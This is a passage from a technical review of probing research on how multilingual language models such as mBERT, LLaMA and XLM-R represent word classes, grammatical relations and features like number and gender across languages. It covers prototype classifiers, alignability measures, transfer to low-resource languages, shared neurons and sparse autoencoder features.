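In mBERT, layers 7 and 8 worked best for relations. For word classes, accuracy was fairly steady from layer 3 to layer 9, except in some languages with little training text, such as Marathi and Tamil. Xu and colleagues used layer 7 for both kinds of category. It was significantly more accurate than mBERT's input layer and a copy of mBERT with random weights. The values they report (W = 0, p = 2.27 × 10⁻¹³) are what a Wilcoxon test gives when one condition is more accurate in all 43 languages.

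Xu and colleagues also varied *m* and found that relatively few dimensions were enough to identify the categories. Geometry alone explains part of this result, because 17 points always fit into 16 dimensions, just as three points always fit on a flat sheet. The part of a word's vector outside those 16 dimensions adds the same amount to its squared distance from every prototype, so it cannot change which prototype is closest. A prototype classifier therefore never needs more than 16 dimensions for UD's 17 word classes, or 36 for its 37 relations. The result is informative about mBERT only to the extent that even fewer dimensions are enough.

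Categories, especially relations, were harder to extract from LLaMA than from mBERT. Xu and colleagues concluded that LLaMA requires a more powerful probe and left this to later work. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a decoder model computes the vector of the first word in a relation before it has processed the second. Another possible reason, which Diego-Simón and colleagues raised for other probes, is that the model encodes syntax in a form that no linear map can capture.

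An average over all relations also hides large differences in accuracy between them. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found such differences, and found that probes do worse on relations whose heads have more diverse vectors. This diversity should be a particular problem for a prototype classifier, which has only one point for each relation.

### Two measures of alignability

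Alignability is how closely the arrangement of prototypes in one language matches that in another. Xu and colleagues measured it in two ways, leaving out categories with fewer than 20 examples.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between prototypes in two languages. Each language has a list of distances, one for every pair of prototypes, which makes 136 distances for 17 word classes. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the pairs have the same order from closest to furthest, and −1 if the order is reversed. RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computational models. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, applied it to BERT by testing whether sentences with similar vectors also had similar syntax trees.

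Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one set of points onto the other. If the rows of *X* and *Y* are the prototypes of two languages, with the categories in the same order, it solves

$$\min_{R} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F$$

where *R* must preserve all lengths and angles, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method needs two spaces with the same number of dimensions and a known pairing between the points. Xu and colleagues could meet both conditions, because they chose *m* themselves and UD provides the same labels in every language. Their score is the share of the variation in the prototypes' positions that the fitted transformation explains.

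Suppose the earlier example also had a second language, with nouns at (0, 0), verbs at (0, 3) and adjectives at (−2, 0). Its prototypes form the same triangle as the first language's after a quarter turn, so both measures give a perfect score. But a classifier from the first language would label a typical verb of the second as an adjective, because (0, 3) is much closer to the first language's adjective prototype at (0, 2) than to its verb prototype at (3, 0).

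RSA is also less strict than Procrustes analysis about the shape of the arrangement. If the verbs of the second language were at (0, 30), the distances would have the same order, so RSA would still give 1, but no rotation could match the two triangles exactly.

Both measures were high for word classes and relations in mBERT and LLaMA. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors already reflect the correspondence between categories, although the categories are not well aligned without a further transformation. They suggest several reasons why some language pairs scored lower, including small treebanks, poor vectors for languages with little training text, and real grammatical differences. They later used the correspondence to label words in 72 languages.

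The choice of languages limits how far these results support claims about all languages. Of the 43 languages tested with mBERT, 29 are Indo-European, as are 18 of the 20 tested with LLaMA. The other two tested with LLaMA are Hungarian and Chinese. Chinese was a deliberate exception, because LLaMA's developers had not included it in the training text.

### Three shuffled baselines

A high score means little without a comparison. If someone exchanged the labels of verbs and adjectives in the second language of the example, RSA would still be 0.5. Xu and colleagues therefore disturbed one language of each pair in three ways, with 100 random versions of each:

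| Baseline | What replaces the prototypes in one language |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same prototypes, randomly exchanged between categories |
| Single examples | One randomly chosen example of each category |
| Random examples | Randomly chosen examples, whatever their category |

The true prototypes were more alignable than all three baselines for almost every pair, at p < 0.001. With 903 pairs of languages for mBERT and 190 for LLaMA, two kinds of category, two measures and three baselines, this amounts to some 13,000 comparisons. Only eight missed the threshold. All eight involved word classes and the baseline of single examples:

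| Model | Languages | Measure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Arabic and Greek | RSA | 0.040 |
| mBERT | Arabic and Dutch | RSA | 0.030 |
| mBERT | Korean and German | RSA | 0.009 |
| mBERT | Arabic and Marathi | Procrustes | 0.130 |
| mBERT | English and Vietnamese | Procrustes | 0.002 |
| mBERT | Korean and Vietnamese | Procrustes | 0.616 |
| LLaMA | Bulgarian and German | Procrustes | 0.027 |
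| LLaMA | Bulgarian and French | Procrustes | 0.007 |

Of the three baselines, shuffled labels are the most informative. If training had placed all categories at equal distances, the correct labels would fit no better than any others. Their better fit shows that some categories lie closer together than others, and that these tend to be the same categories in both languages. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern, in which language models encoded related word classes jointly, and word classes jointly with related grammatical relations. This pattern was the same across languages.

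Comparing the prototypes with single examples mainly tests the benefit of averaging. The average of many nouns shows where nouns lie more reliably than one noun does, so single examples should usually fit worse whatever the model has learned. The exceptions are therefore not strong evidence against alignability. The small p-values also show only how consistently the true prototypes beat the random versions, which could still be by a small margin.

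### Labels, separate maps and the missing untrained model

The probe uses UD labels both to choose which words go into each average and to train the map that separates the averages. Xu and colleagues fitted a separate map for each language, and training does not determine a map's rotation, because rotating *A* and all the prototypes together leaves every distance and probability unchanged. The maps for two languages could therefore differ by a rotation even if mBERT encoded nouns and verbs in exactly the same directions in both.

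Aligning two languages' vectors therefore cannot show whether the languages share the same directions inside a model. Alignment may not even require a shared model. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found that a single rotation could align the vectors of models each trained on only one language.

The distances between prototypes also depend on more than the model. Training pushes all categories apart, and those that are hard to separate probably end up closer together. Names and common nouns may be hard to tell apart in many languages because they appear in similar positions. Other classes, such as determiners, have so few members that a map can cluster them tightly using word identity alone. Commas and numerals consist of the same word pieces in many languages, so even an untrained multilingual network could start with identical vectors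 for them.

The obvious way to measure these effects is to fit the same maps to an untrained model and calculate its alignability. Xu and colleagues had an untrained copy of mBERT, but they used it and the input layer only to compare accuracy. Their three shuffled baselines can't replace an alignability test on an untrained model, because they all use vectors from the trained model. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends shuffling to correct for similarity that arises merely from small samples and long vectors, which is a different problem from separating the effect of training from the effects of the input text and the network's design.

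Experiments in other fields show why the comparison matters. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), the average RSA score for two untrained image networks was 0.619, higher than the 0.408 for two networks trained to recognise textures. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained and untrained speech models. RSA barely distinguished the two on vectors for single moments of speech, but the trained models scored clearly higher on whole utterances. They concluded that researchers should always report results for untrained networks.

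An untrained baseline might well support Xu and colleagues, but it would have to be a fair one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) used RSA to compare image networks with activity in the human visual cortex, and found that whether trained or untrained networks matched it better depended on how the researchers normalised the data. Untrained networks can also share some meaningful structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how much each untrained image network had in common with the others. This measure did not predict how well the network matched activity in the visual cortex of macaques (r = 0.06, compared with 0.74 for trained networks), but it did predict how well the network matched people's choices of the odd one out among objects (r = 0.67).

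Word meaning could explain alignability, just as it could explain transfer. Nouns often name objects and verbs often describe actions, so the prototypes might align even without a shared grammatical category. Houghton and colleagues reduced this problem in English by using only word forms that occur as both noun and verb. They also chose 49 noun forms that occur as both subject and object. Prototypes built from such words in several languages would be a stricter test.

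### Prototypes without a learned map

In another experiment with LLaMA, Xu and colleagues used in-context learning instead of a learned map. In in-context learning, the model continues a pattern from examples of a task in its input, with no change to its weights. The input contained nine sentences with a label for every word, followed by a new sentence. LLaMA labelled the new sentence one word at a time, and each label was added to the input for the next word.

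They first tested whether LLaMA could label the nine demonstration sentences themselves, by presenting them again as new sentences. For each word, they also saved the vector from which LLaMA was about to generate the label. They averaged these vectors by word class and assigned each word to the class with the nearest average, without any map. To check whether the names of the labels mattered, they repeated the test with three other sets. These are the results for English, in percent:

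| Labels in the demonstrations | LLaMA's own answers | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| UD labels, such as NOUN | 99.4 | 92.7 |
| UD labels exchanged between classes | 99.4 | 93.5 |
| Arbitrary letters | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Words, such as *adverb* | 99.2 | 96.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations create a space in which distance to a prototype is enough to identify a word's class. Their method avoids the objection that a trained map produced the arrangement. But the input already contained the correct label for every word, so LLaMA could copy it. The vectors came from the point where the model was about to generate that label, so they may have clustered by the next token rather than by word class. The results for arbitrary letters fit this explanation, since these labels had no prior connection to grammar but gave the highest prototype accuracy.

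The prototypes also came from the same words that the classifier later labeled. If a class had only one example, its prototype was identical to that example, so the classifier was almost certain to label it correctly.

LLaMA did much worse on new sentences, which are a better test. Accuracy could fall further when the demonstrations were in English and the new sentence was in another language. Xu and colleagues then trained a small network to move the vectors of new words towards the prototypes of the demonstrations, using labelled sentences in Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French and Russian. This raised accuracy considerably, both within a language and from English to other languages, so the vectors contained useful information about word class that LLaMA's own answers did not reflect. However, the network had an intermediate layer and learned from labels in five languages, so its success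 doesn't show that LLaMA had already aligned the classes.

### Graded membership

A prototype classifier gives each word a probability for every class. These probabilities depend on the scale of the map, so a noun probability of 0.84 does not mean that a word is "84 percent noun". If all the coordinates in the first example doubled, the word would still be nearest to the noun prototype, but its noun probability would rise from 0.84 to more than 0.999.

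A high probability also doesn't mean that a word is typical. A word at (−5, 0) is far from all three prototypes, yet its noun probability is 0.98, the same as for a word exactly on the noun prototype. The probability depends only on the differences between the word's squared distances to the prototypes, and the other two are even further away than the noun prototype.

In linguistics, a prototype is a clear case of a category, and other members resemble it to varying degrees. According to Milička and colleagues, recent Czech grammars define the main word classes by typical combinations of meaning and function. Nouns typically serve as subjects or objects, verbs as predicates, adjectives as modifiers, and adverbs as expressions of circumstances such as time or manner. Other combinations, such as a noun in a predicate, may be borderline cases. The typical combinations resemble Croft's favoured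 pairings of meaning and use.

A classifier's prototype is a statistical average and may not be close to any actual word. It also depends on how often each word occurs in the treebank. If a few unusual verbs made up half of all verb occurrences, they would pull the verb prototype towards them, but a linguist would not consider them more typical just because they were frequent.

Milička and colleagues looked for core and borderline members of word classes in French, Czech, Finnish, Russian and English. They used the word2vec classifier with a three-number bottleneck described earlier, without prototypes. They trained it to predict the share of each word form's uses that fell in each class. They split the words into two halves, keeping all forms of a dictionary word together, and trained a separate network on each half.

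The arms for nouns, verbs and adjectives in the French chart also appeared in the other four languages, with a more or less blurred region between them. Numerals also formed their own arm, although some grammars do not treat them as a separate class. The English arms for nouns and verbs were especially close, with words such as *laugh*, *attempts* and *drowning* in between. In Finnish, the two networks produced quite different shapes. Milička and colleagues suggest that this may be because the verb "to be" and the negative verb were both in the same half of the data.

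They interpret these patterns as evidence that word classes have a clear core and a fuzzy edge. However, much of the overlap comes from words with several uses, such as *laugh*, whose noun and verb uses share a single word2vec vector. The training target also divided *laugh* between the two classes, so the network was trained to treat it as a mixture. The word's position between nouns and verbs therefore does not show that any particular use of *laugh* is only partly a noun.

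Russian adjectives provide better evidence for graded membership. Many have a long form that can modify a noun, as in *molodoy muzhchina* ("young man"), and a short form that is typically a predicate, as in *muzhchina molod* ("the man is young"). UD labels both as adjectives, but in the charts only short forms, such as *nuzhen* ("needed"), overlapped with verbs. Croft's account would predict this kind of difference, because short forms are property words used as predicates, which is the typical role of verbs. A classifier with a single prototype for adjectives would average the two forms.

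To test for graded membership in mBERT, researchers could measure how far each occurrence of a word is from the average of its class. They could then check whether words that pass fewer of a language's own tests for that class are further away.

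## Languages with little or no training text

All 43 languages in which Xu and colleagues compared prototypes appear in mBERT's training text. In a second experiment, they labelled words in 72 languages, 22 of which do not appear there. Those 22 include Faroese, the language of the Faroe Islands, and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Without labelled sentences in either language, their method chose the right word class for 84.6 percent of words in Faroese but only 20.9 percent in Amharic. Since both languages are missing from the training text, something else must explain the difference.

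### One function for every language

The first experiment used a separate map for each language. The second uses one function, *f*, for all of them. Xu and colleagues started from the English prototypes $\mathbf{c}_k$ and labelled sentences in 28 other languages. They trained *f* to move each word's mBERT vector towards the prototype of its class, whatever the language. For a language with no labelled sentences, the method picks the class *k* with the smallest squared distance

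$$\lVert f(\mathbf{x}) - h(\mathbf{c}_k) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is a linear map, learned together with *f*, that shifts the English prototypes to positions that suit all the training languages. If a few labelled sentences are available in a language *L*, the method uses them to fit a linear map $g_L$ for that language alone, and the distance becomes

$$\lVert g_L(f(\mathbf{x})) - \mathbf{c}_k \rVert^2$$

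Meta-learning simulates this situation many times during training. Each round fits $g_L$ on some labelled sentences from one language and checks the result on another 30. For a new language, *f* stays fixed and only $g_L$ is learned.

The function *f* is a two-layer network. For word classes it has about 205,000 parameters, compared with about 25,000 for a linear map with the same input and output sizes. Such a network could group nouns together even if mBERT placed them differently in each of the 28 languages, so its success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors than a linear probe's would be. Success on languages that *f* was not trained on is more informative, because their vectors must at least resemble those of some training language.

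These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Task | 13 high-resource languages | 30 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Word classes, no labelled sentences | 90.8 | 56.6 |
| Word classes, 50 labelled sentences | 91.0 | 62.5 |
| Relations, no labelled sentences | 84.7 | 53.1 |
| Relations, 50 labelled sentences | 85.6 | 60.8 |

The comparison somewhat favors the high-resource languages, because 12 of the 13 were among the 28 used to train *f* and the other, English, was the source of the prototypes. But *f* also did well on Czech (92.1 percent), Danish (89.5) and Slovenian (88.5), which have large treebanks and were not among the 28. UDapter, a multilingual parser that adds trainable parts to mBERT and sets them using a database of language properties, also scored much higher on the high-resource group (97.0 percent) than on the low-resource one (58.4).

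The low-resource average covers 30 languages, eight of which appear in mBERT's training text. Word-class scores without labelled sentences average 75 percent for those eight and 50 percent for the other 22, whose scores range from 12.9 to 84.6 percent.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of *f* on 43 languages, and concluded that a diverse set of training languages is critical. The improvement seems to be almost entirely in the languages they added. Telugu's score, for example, rose from 78.2 to 90.4 percent. For the 26 low-resource languages that neither version was trained on, the average was 53.7 percent with 28 training languages and 53.4 percent with 43.

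### What labelled sentences add

A few labelled sentences help some languages much more than others. These are the word-class accuracies for four languages that are missing from mBERT's training text:

| Language | No labelled sentences | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese | 84.6 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 37.7 | 43.8 | 64.3 | 76.3 |
| Amharic | 20.9 | 14.9 | 29.7 | 49.0 |
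| Mbyá Guaraní | 12.9 | 14.9 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

Faroese has little room to improve. Naija's score doubles, so its vectors must already have contained the information, in a form that *f* alone could not match to the prototypes. Part of the difficulty may be that much of Naija's vocabulary comes from English. A word that has a different function in Naija, such as *go*, which can mark the future, could easily end up near the wrong prototype.

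Results for Amharic get worse with ten sentences, perhaps because they are too few to fit the 1,024 weights of $g_L$. With 200 sentences, the results are still well behind those for Naija. On relations, the Amharic score rises from 18.2 to 47.7 percent with ten sentences but reaches only 48.4 with 200. This could happen if the map quickly learned which relations are most common and the vectors contained little else it could use. A baseline that always guessed the most common label would show how much of the improvement came from this.

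### Script and related languages

Faroese is closely related to Icelandic, and both use the Latin alphabet. Icelandic is in mBERT's training text and among the 28 languages used to train *f*. Amharic also has relatives in both sets, Arabic and Hebrew, but neither uses its Ge'ez script.

The script matters because mBERT has to build every word from a fixed list of word pieces. *UNKs Everywhere* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this is impossible, using a separate vocabulary made for each of 21 languages. mBERT's pieces couldn't spell 86 percent of the entries for Amharic, compared with 1 to 3 percent for Māori, Ilokano, Guaraní and Wolof, which are also missing from mBERT's training text but use the Latin alphabet. mBERT replaces every word it can't spell with the same unknown-word marker, so thousands of different Amharic words start out with the same vector. Later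 layers can add information about position and neighbouring words, but most of the neighbours are unknown too.

Pfeiffer and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.80 between the share of unknown entries and mBERT's accuracy at recognising names in a language it had not been trained to label. The share of entries a language had in common with mBERT's vocabulary predicted accuracy less well, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance improved substantially when they gave the model new word vectors for the unfamiliar scripts. But they also trained on plain text in those languages, so part of the gain may have come from the text.

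Rewriting a language in another script, which leaves its grammar unchanged, can help test whether grammar explains a model's poor results. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) studies 15 languages missing from mBERT's training text. It compares mBERT, trained on labelled sentences in each language, with a strong system that does not use a pretrained language model's contextual vectors. In Faroese, mBERT was slightly better at identifying word classes (96.3 percent against 95.4). In Uyghur, a relative of Turkish usually written in Arabic script, it was much worse (77.0 percent against 90.0). Rewriting the hardest languages in a script that mBERT handles better, usually Latin, brought large gains. Differences in grammar cannot explain those gains, because only the script changed.

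The languages that mBERT handled well from the start had a close relative in its training text, written in the same script. Mbyá Guaraní had no such relative and scored lowest of all 72 languages, below even Amharic. mBERT can spell nearly all of the related Guaraní vocabulary that Pfeiffer and colleagues tested, so knowing the letters is evidently not enough. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that even Luxembourgish, which it treats as a best case because it is close to well-resourced neighbours, still needs language-specific work.

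### Small treebanks and real differences in grammar

Treebank size cannot explain the contrast between Faroese and Amharic, whose treebanks have 1,208 and 1,074 sentences. It may have affected the scores of other languages, such as Assyrian, with 57 sentences, and Warlpiri, an Australian language, with 55. Xu and colleagues counted a word as wrong if its class had fewer than 20 examples, which is more likely in a tiny treebank. Scores from so few sentences are also imprecise.

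The effect of real grammatical differences is harder to isolate. Croft cites Guaraní as a language in which words for properties take verbal inflection, so a shared adjective prototype might fit it badly. But adjectives make up far too small a share of most texts to explain an 87 percent error rate.

Vietnamese is a more useful case because mBERT's training text includes it. It scored 67.1 percent when *f* was trained without it and 86.3 percent when *f* was trained with it. Its vectors therefore contain much information about word classes, but the function learned from the other 28 languages does not extract it well. The cause could be Vietnamese grammar, the way annotators apply UD's classes to it, or a different arrangement of the vectors. Xu and colleagues mention grammatical differences, poor representations and too little labelled data as possible causes of the variation between languages,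 but leave open how much each contributes.

### Transfer to 105 languages

De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, estimated the effects of several such factors together. They took XLM-R, an encoder model trained on web text in 100 languages, and trained a separate copy to label word classes for each of 65 languages. They then tested every copy on 105 languages. Because this training changes the model itself, the scores measure how well a newly learned skill transfers to another language, but don't directly measure what a frozen model's vectors have in common across languages.

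Accuracy averaged 94.1 percent within a language and 57.4 percent between languages. A regression gave these effects on accuracy, in percentage points:

| Property of the two languages | Effect |
|---|---|
| The test language is in XLM-R's training text | +19.2 |
| Their basic vocabulary differs as much as possible, rather than as little as possible | −12.7 |
| Both are in the training text (in addition to the separate effects) | +7.4 |
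| They belong to the same family | +6.8 |
| The language used for labelled training is in XLM-R's training text | +5.6 |
| They have the same type of writing system, such as an alphabet | +3.6 |
| They have the same writing system | +1.4 |
| They have the same basic order of subject, verb and object | +1.3 |

The published standard errors for shared family and for both languages being in the training text equal the effects themselves. This is probably a typing error, since de Vries and colleagues describe every effect as significant, but the precision of those two figures is unknown. Together, the factors explain 47 percent of the variation. Unmeasured differences between individual languages and families account for another 44 percent, and the test language matters much more than the language of the labelled sentences.

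The small effect of a shared script is compatible with the results for Amharic. The regression measures whether two languages share a script, while the problem with Amharic is that mBERT has almost no word pieces for its script. A model can transfer between Russian and English if it has learned from plenty of text in both alphabets. De Vries and colleagues found that transfer between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets can work well, but transfer between alphabets and Chinese characters tends to be poor.

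The results of de Vries and colleagues also confirm that a close relative can make up for a language's absence from the training text. Twelve of the 65 languages used for labelled training were not in XLM-R's training text. Nine of them were among the worst quarter of languages to transfer from. The other three were Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian, each of which is mutually intelligible in writing with a language that XLM-R was trained on. Counting these three as part of the training text raised the share of variation that the study's factors explained from 47 to 55 percent.

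English ranked only 19th of the 65 languages to transfer from. Romanian was best on average, with 81.5 percent on test languages in XLM-R's training text and 49.8 percent on the rest. *MasakhaPOS* (2023), which covers 20 African languages, also warns that English may be a poor choice for distant languages. Some low scores in experiments that transfer from English may therefore be due to that choice.

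### A probe for every feature in UD

In *Universal and Independent*, Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022) tested whether probes could recover grammatical features within each language, instead of whether probes transfer between languages. They built a program that turns UD's annotations into 1,927 probing tasks, covering 80 finer features, such as number and tense, in 104 languages. For each task, they trained a linear probe on frozen vectors from mBERT and XLM-R.

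Scores were highest for well-resourced languages and lower for under-resourced ones outside the Indo-European family. Scores differed significantly between language families (p = 0.0005 for both models) but not between scripts (p = 0.52 for mBERT and 0.39 for XLM-R). Serikov and colleagues list Amharic among the languages with high scores, which is surprising if mBERT cannot represent most Amharic words.

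Their use of a weighted F1 score, which gives common labels more weight, may explain this. If 95 percent of the examples in a task are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores about 0.93. They describe their control task as an average over several runs. Averaging reduces random variation, but it does not measure memorisation, as Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels do, or detect a probe that always gives the most common answer. Each task also used a single vector for the whole sentence, so the scores are not directly comparable with word-class accuracy.

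Serikov and colleagues also suspect a bias towards features that are common in European languages. Mood and polarity were among the ten best-scoring features, while noun class and Hebrew verb patterns were among the ten worst. mBERT did well on case in general but much worse in Hungarian and Amharic, whose sets of cases differ from those of most European languages. However, a feature with many possible values is harder to predict in any language, and some of the best scores came from features where nearly every example had the same value. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the models are biased towards European grammar.

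### How much of the evidence is about English

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, released by July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in transformers, the type of network to which mBERT and LLaMA belong. Of these articles, 91 percent tested English and 69 percent tested no other language. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the results, or 58 percent with its variants. Studies of transfer are more varied but similarly imbalanced. For example, *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) tests word-class transfer to 20 languages, 13 of them Indo-European.

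Of the 147 studies in the review that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The studies reported success about equally often for every kind of syntactic phenomenon, although the models' outputs were clearly better on some than on others.

Graichen and colleagues also analysed more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies and 113 languages. They graded the languages on a five-level scale of digital support, which reflects the language technology and datasets available for each. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each level, after they controlled for the phenomenon tested, the type of model and differences between studies. Word classes and similar properties of words were among the easiest phenomena they compared, so task difficulty does not explain the poor word-class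 scores for languages such as Amharic. The rise can't be attributed to training text alone, because languages with more text usually also have larger treebanks and better-tested annotations.

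## Number, gender and tense: shared neurons and sparse features

An mBERT vector contains 768 numbers, which researchers call neurons, and most of the probes described so far could use all of them. Some researchers have tried to find out which neurons carry a grammatical category, and whether the same neurons carry it in different languages. Much of this work concerns categories that many languages express through the forms of words, such as number, gender and tense.

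### The fifty most informative neurons

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for shared neurons in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They covered 43 languages and 14 categories, using vectors from each model's last layer.

Nobody could test every possible set of neurons, because 768 neurons form 2⁷⁶⁸ sets. Stańczak and colleagues instead trained one linear probe that can make predictions from any set. If *C* is a set of neurons and *π* is a value such as "plural", the probe's overall prediction is an average over all sets:

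$$p(\pi \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_{C} p(\pi \mid \mathbf{h}, C)\, p(C)$$

*C* is a latent variable, meaning that its value is not in the data. Summing over all possible values of *C* would take too long, so training uses random sets of neurons. For each set, it hides all other neurons from the probe and improves the probe's predictions from those in the set. Training also adjusts each neuron's probability of entering a set. Afterwards, a greedy search starts with the most informative neuron and repeatedly adds the one that helps most in combination with those already chosen, until it has 50. No dictionary word had forms in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

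Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 768 would have about three in common (50 × 50 / 768). The sets for two languages had about ten in common on average. Stańczak and colleagues compared each pair of languages with random sets, using a stricter threshold to allow for the large number of pairs. These are the percentages of pairs with significant overlap, for the categories with more than 100 pairs:

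| Category | Pairs of languages | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Word class | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Person | 276 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Aspect | 153 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Number was the most widely shared of these categories in all three models. Categories with more possible values generally had less overlap, which may help explain the low figures for case. Overlap was greater between closely related languages and for languages with more training text.

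Stańczak and colleagues concluded that a larger model shares fewer neurons, perhaps because it has less need to reuse them. The table supports this for most categories, but significant overlap is much more common in the larger model for number and word class, which account for almost half of all the comparisons. One reason may be that XLM-R large has longer vectors. Random sets of neurons overlap less in a longer vector, so a smaller overlap can be significant.

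Neuron overlap can overstate how much two languages share, because the same neuron could have high values for plurals in one language and low values in the other. It can also understate how much they share. If both languages encode number along the same direction, spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, the search may pick a different 50 neurons for each language.

More recent decoder models also share some neurons across languages. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1 percent of neurons whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, the sets for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by 10 percent on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2 percent, compared with 1 percent expected for random sets. However, the Chinese tests included agreement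 between nouns and classifiers, which are words placed between a numeral and a noun and have no close equivalent in English. For subject-verb number agreement alone, overlap ranged from 72 percent for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. In seven models, this lowered accuracy on new English sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for random neurons. The models therefore use these neurons in English. Showing that they use the shared ones for the same purpose in Russian would require setting neurons selected on English to zero and testing the model on Russian.

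### From neurons to sparse features

Such a test would be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Changing such a neuron to alter a verb's number may change other things as well.

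A network need not give each concept its own neuron. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts in three dimensions. A network could encode "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). It could equally well use (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) if the next layer's weights changed to match. In the second version, every neuron helps encode every concept. A network may also encode more concepts than it has neurons, in which case some concepts must share neurons.

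A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation, which is zero for most features in any given vector. The constant **b** is the same for all vectors, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training uses no labels for what the features should mean. In the basic version, it minimises the size of this error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations.

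For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with activations that add up to 2.8. It is also twice the third direction, with a single activation of 2. The second description has the lower penalty. A researcher would therefore see two active neurons but one active feature in the autoencoder.

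### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues applied this method to two decoder models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English text, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. The experiment used UD treebanks in those 23 languages. Each autoencoder had about 32,800 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the vectors.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the Llama autoencoder on mostly English text, so they checked how well it worked on nine languages. They replaced the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, on a scale where deleting the vectors scores 0 and leaving them intact scores 1. The results ranged from 0.81 for Chinese to 0.93 for French and English. But an autoencoder trained mainly on English may lack features specific to Hindi or Chinese,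 and may represent those languages with features that also suit English, which would make the languages seem to share more than they do.

For every language and category, the team trained a linear probe on layer 16, the middle of the model. They summed the vectors of all the words in each sentence, so the probe cannot show which word is plural or in the past tense. Long sentences also have larger summed vectors and are more likely to contain a plural, so sentence length alone could help the probe detect plurals.

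The next step was to rank the features by their influence on each probe. The direct method would be to replace one feature's activation with its value from a contrasting sentence, record the effect, and repeat this for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying a slope by a change:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \, (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

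In this formula, *a* is a feature's activation in the original sentence ("clean") or the contrasting one ("patch"), and *m* is the probe's score. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the activation would drop from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Such an estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the two activations, so Brinkmann and colleagues combined slopes from ten points. In this experiment the slope should be constant, because the probe is linear and uses the same layer as the autoencoder. Because they share a layer, the ranking does not involve the model's later layers, where it prepares its output.

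Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential features for each language and category. The overlap between languages (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct ones) reached 50 percent for some categories. For two languages, that would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. Overlap was greatest for categories that many languages have, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models. Feature 22,860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Only 13 of the 23 languages use the Latin alphabet, so at least two of those 15 use another script.

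However, features that influence many probes may not be specific to one category. The features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.9 percent across all pairs of grammatical values. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words express gender and number together, as French *il* ("he") does. Features active in most sentences could also add to the overlap, because their activations accumulate when the word vectors are summed.

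### Deleting features from the probe's input

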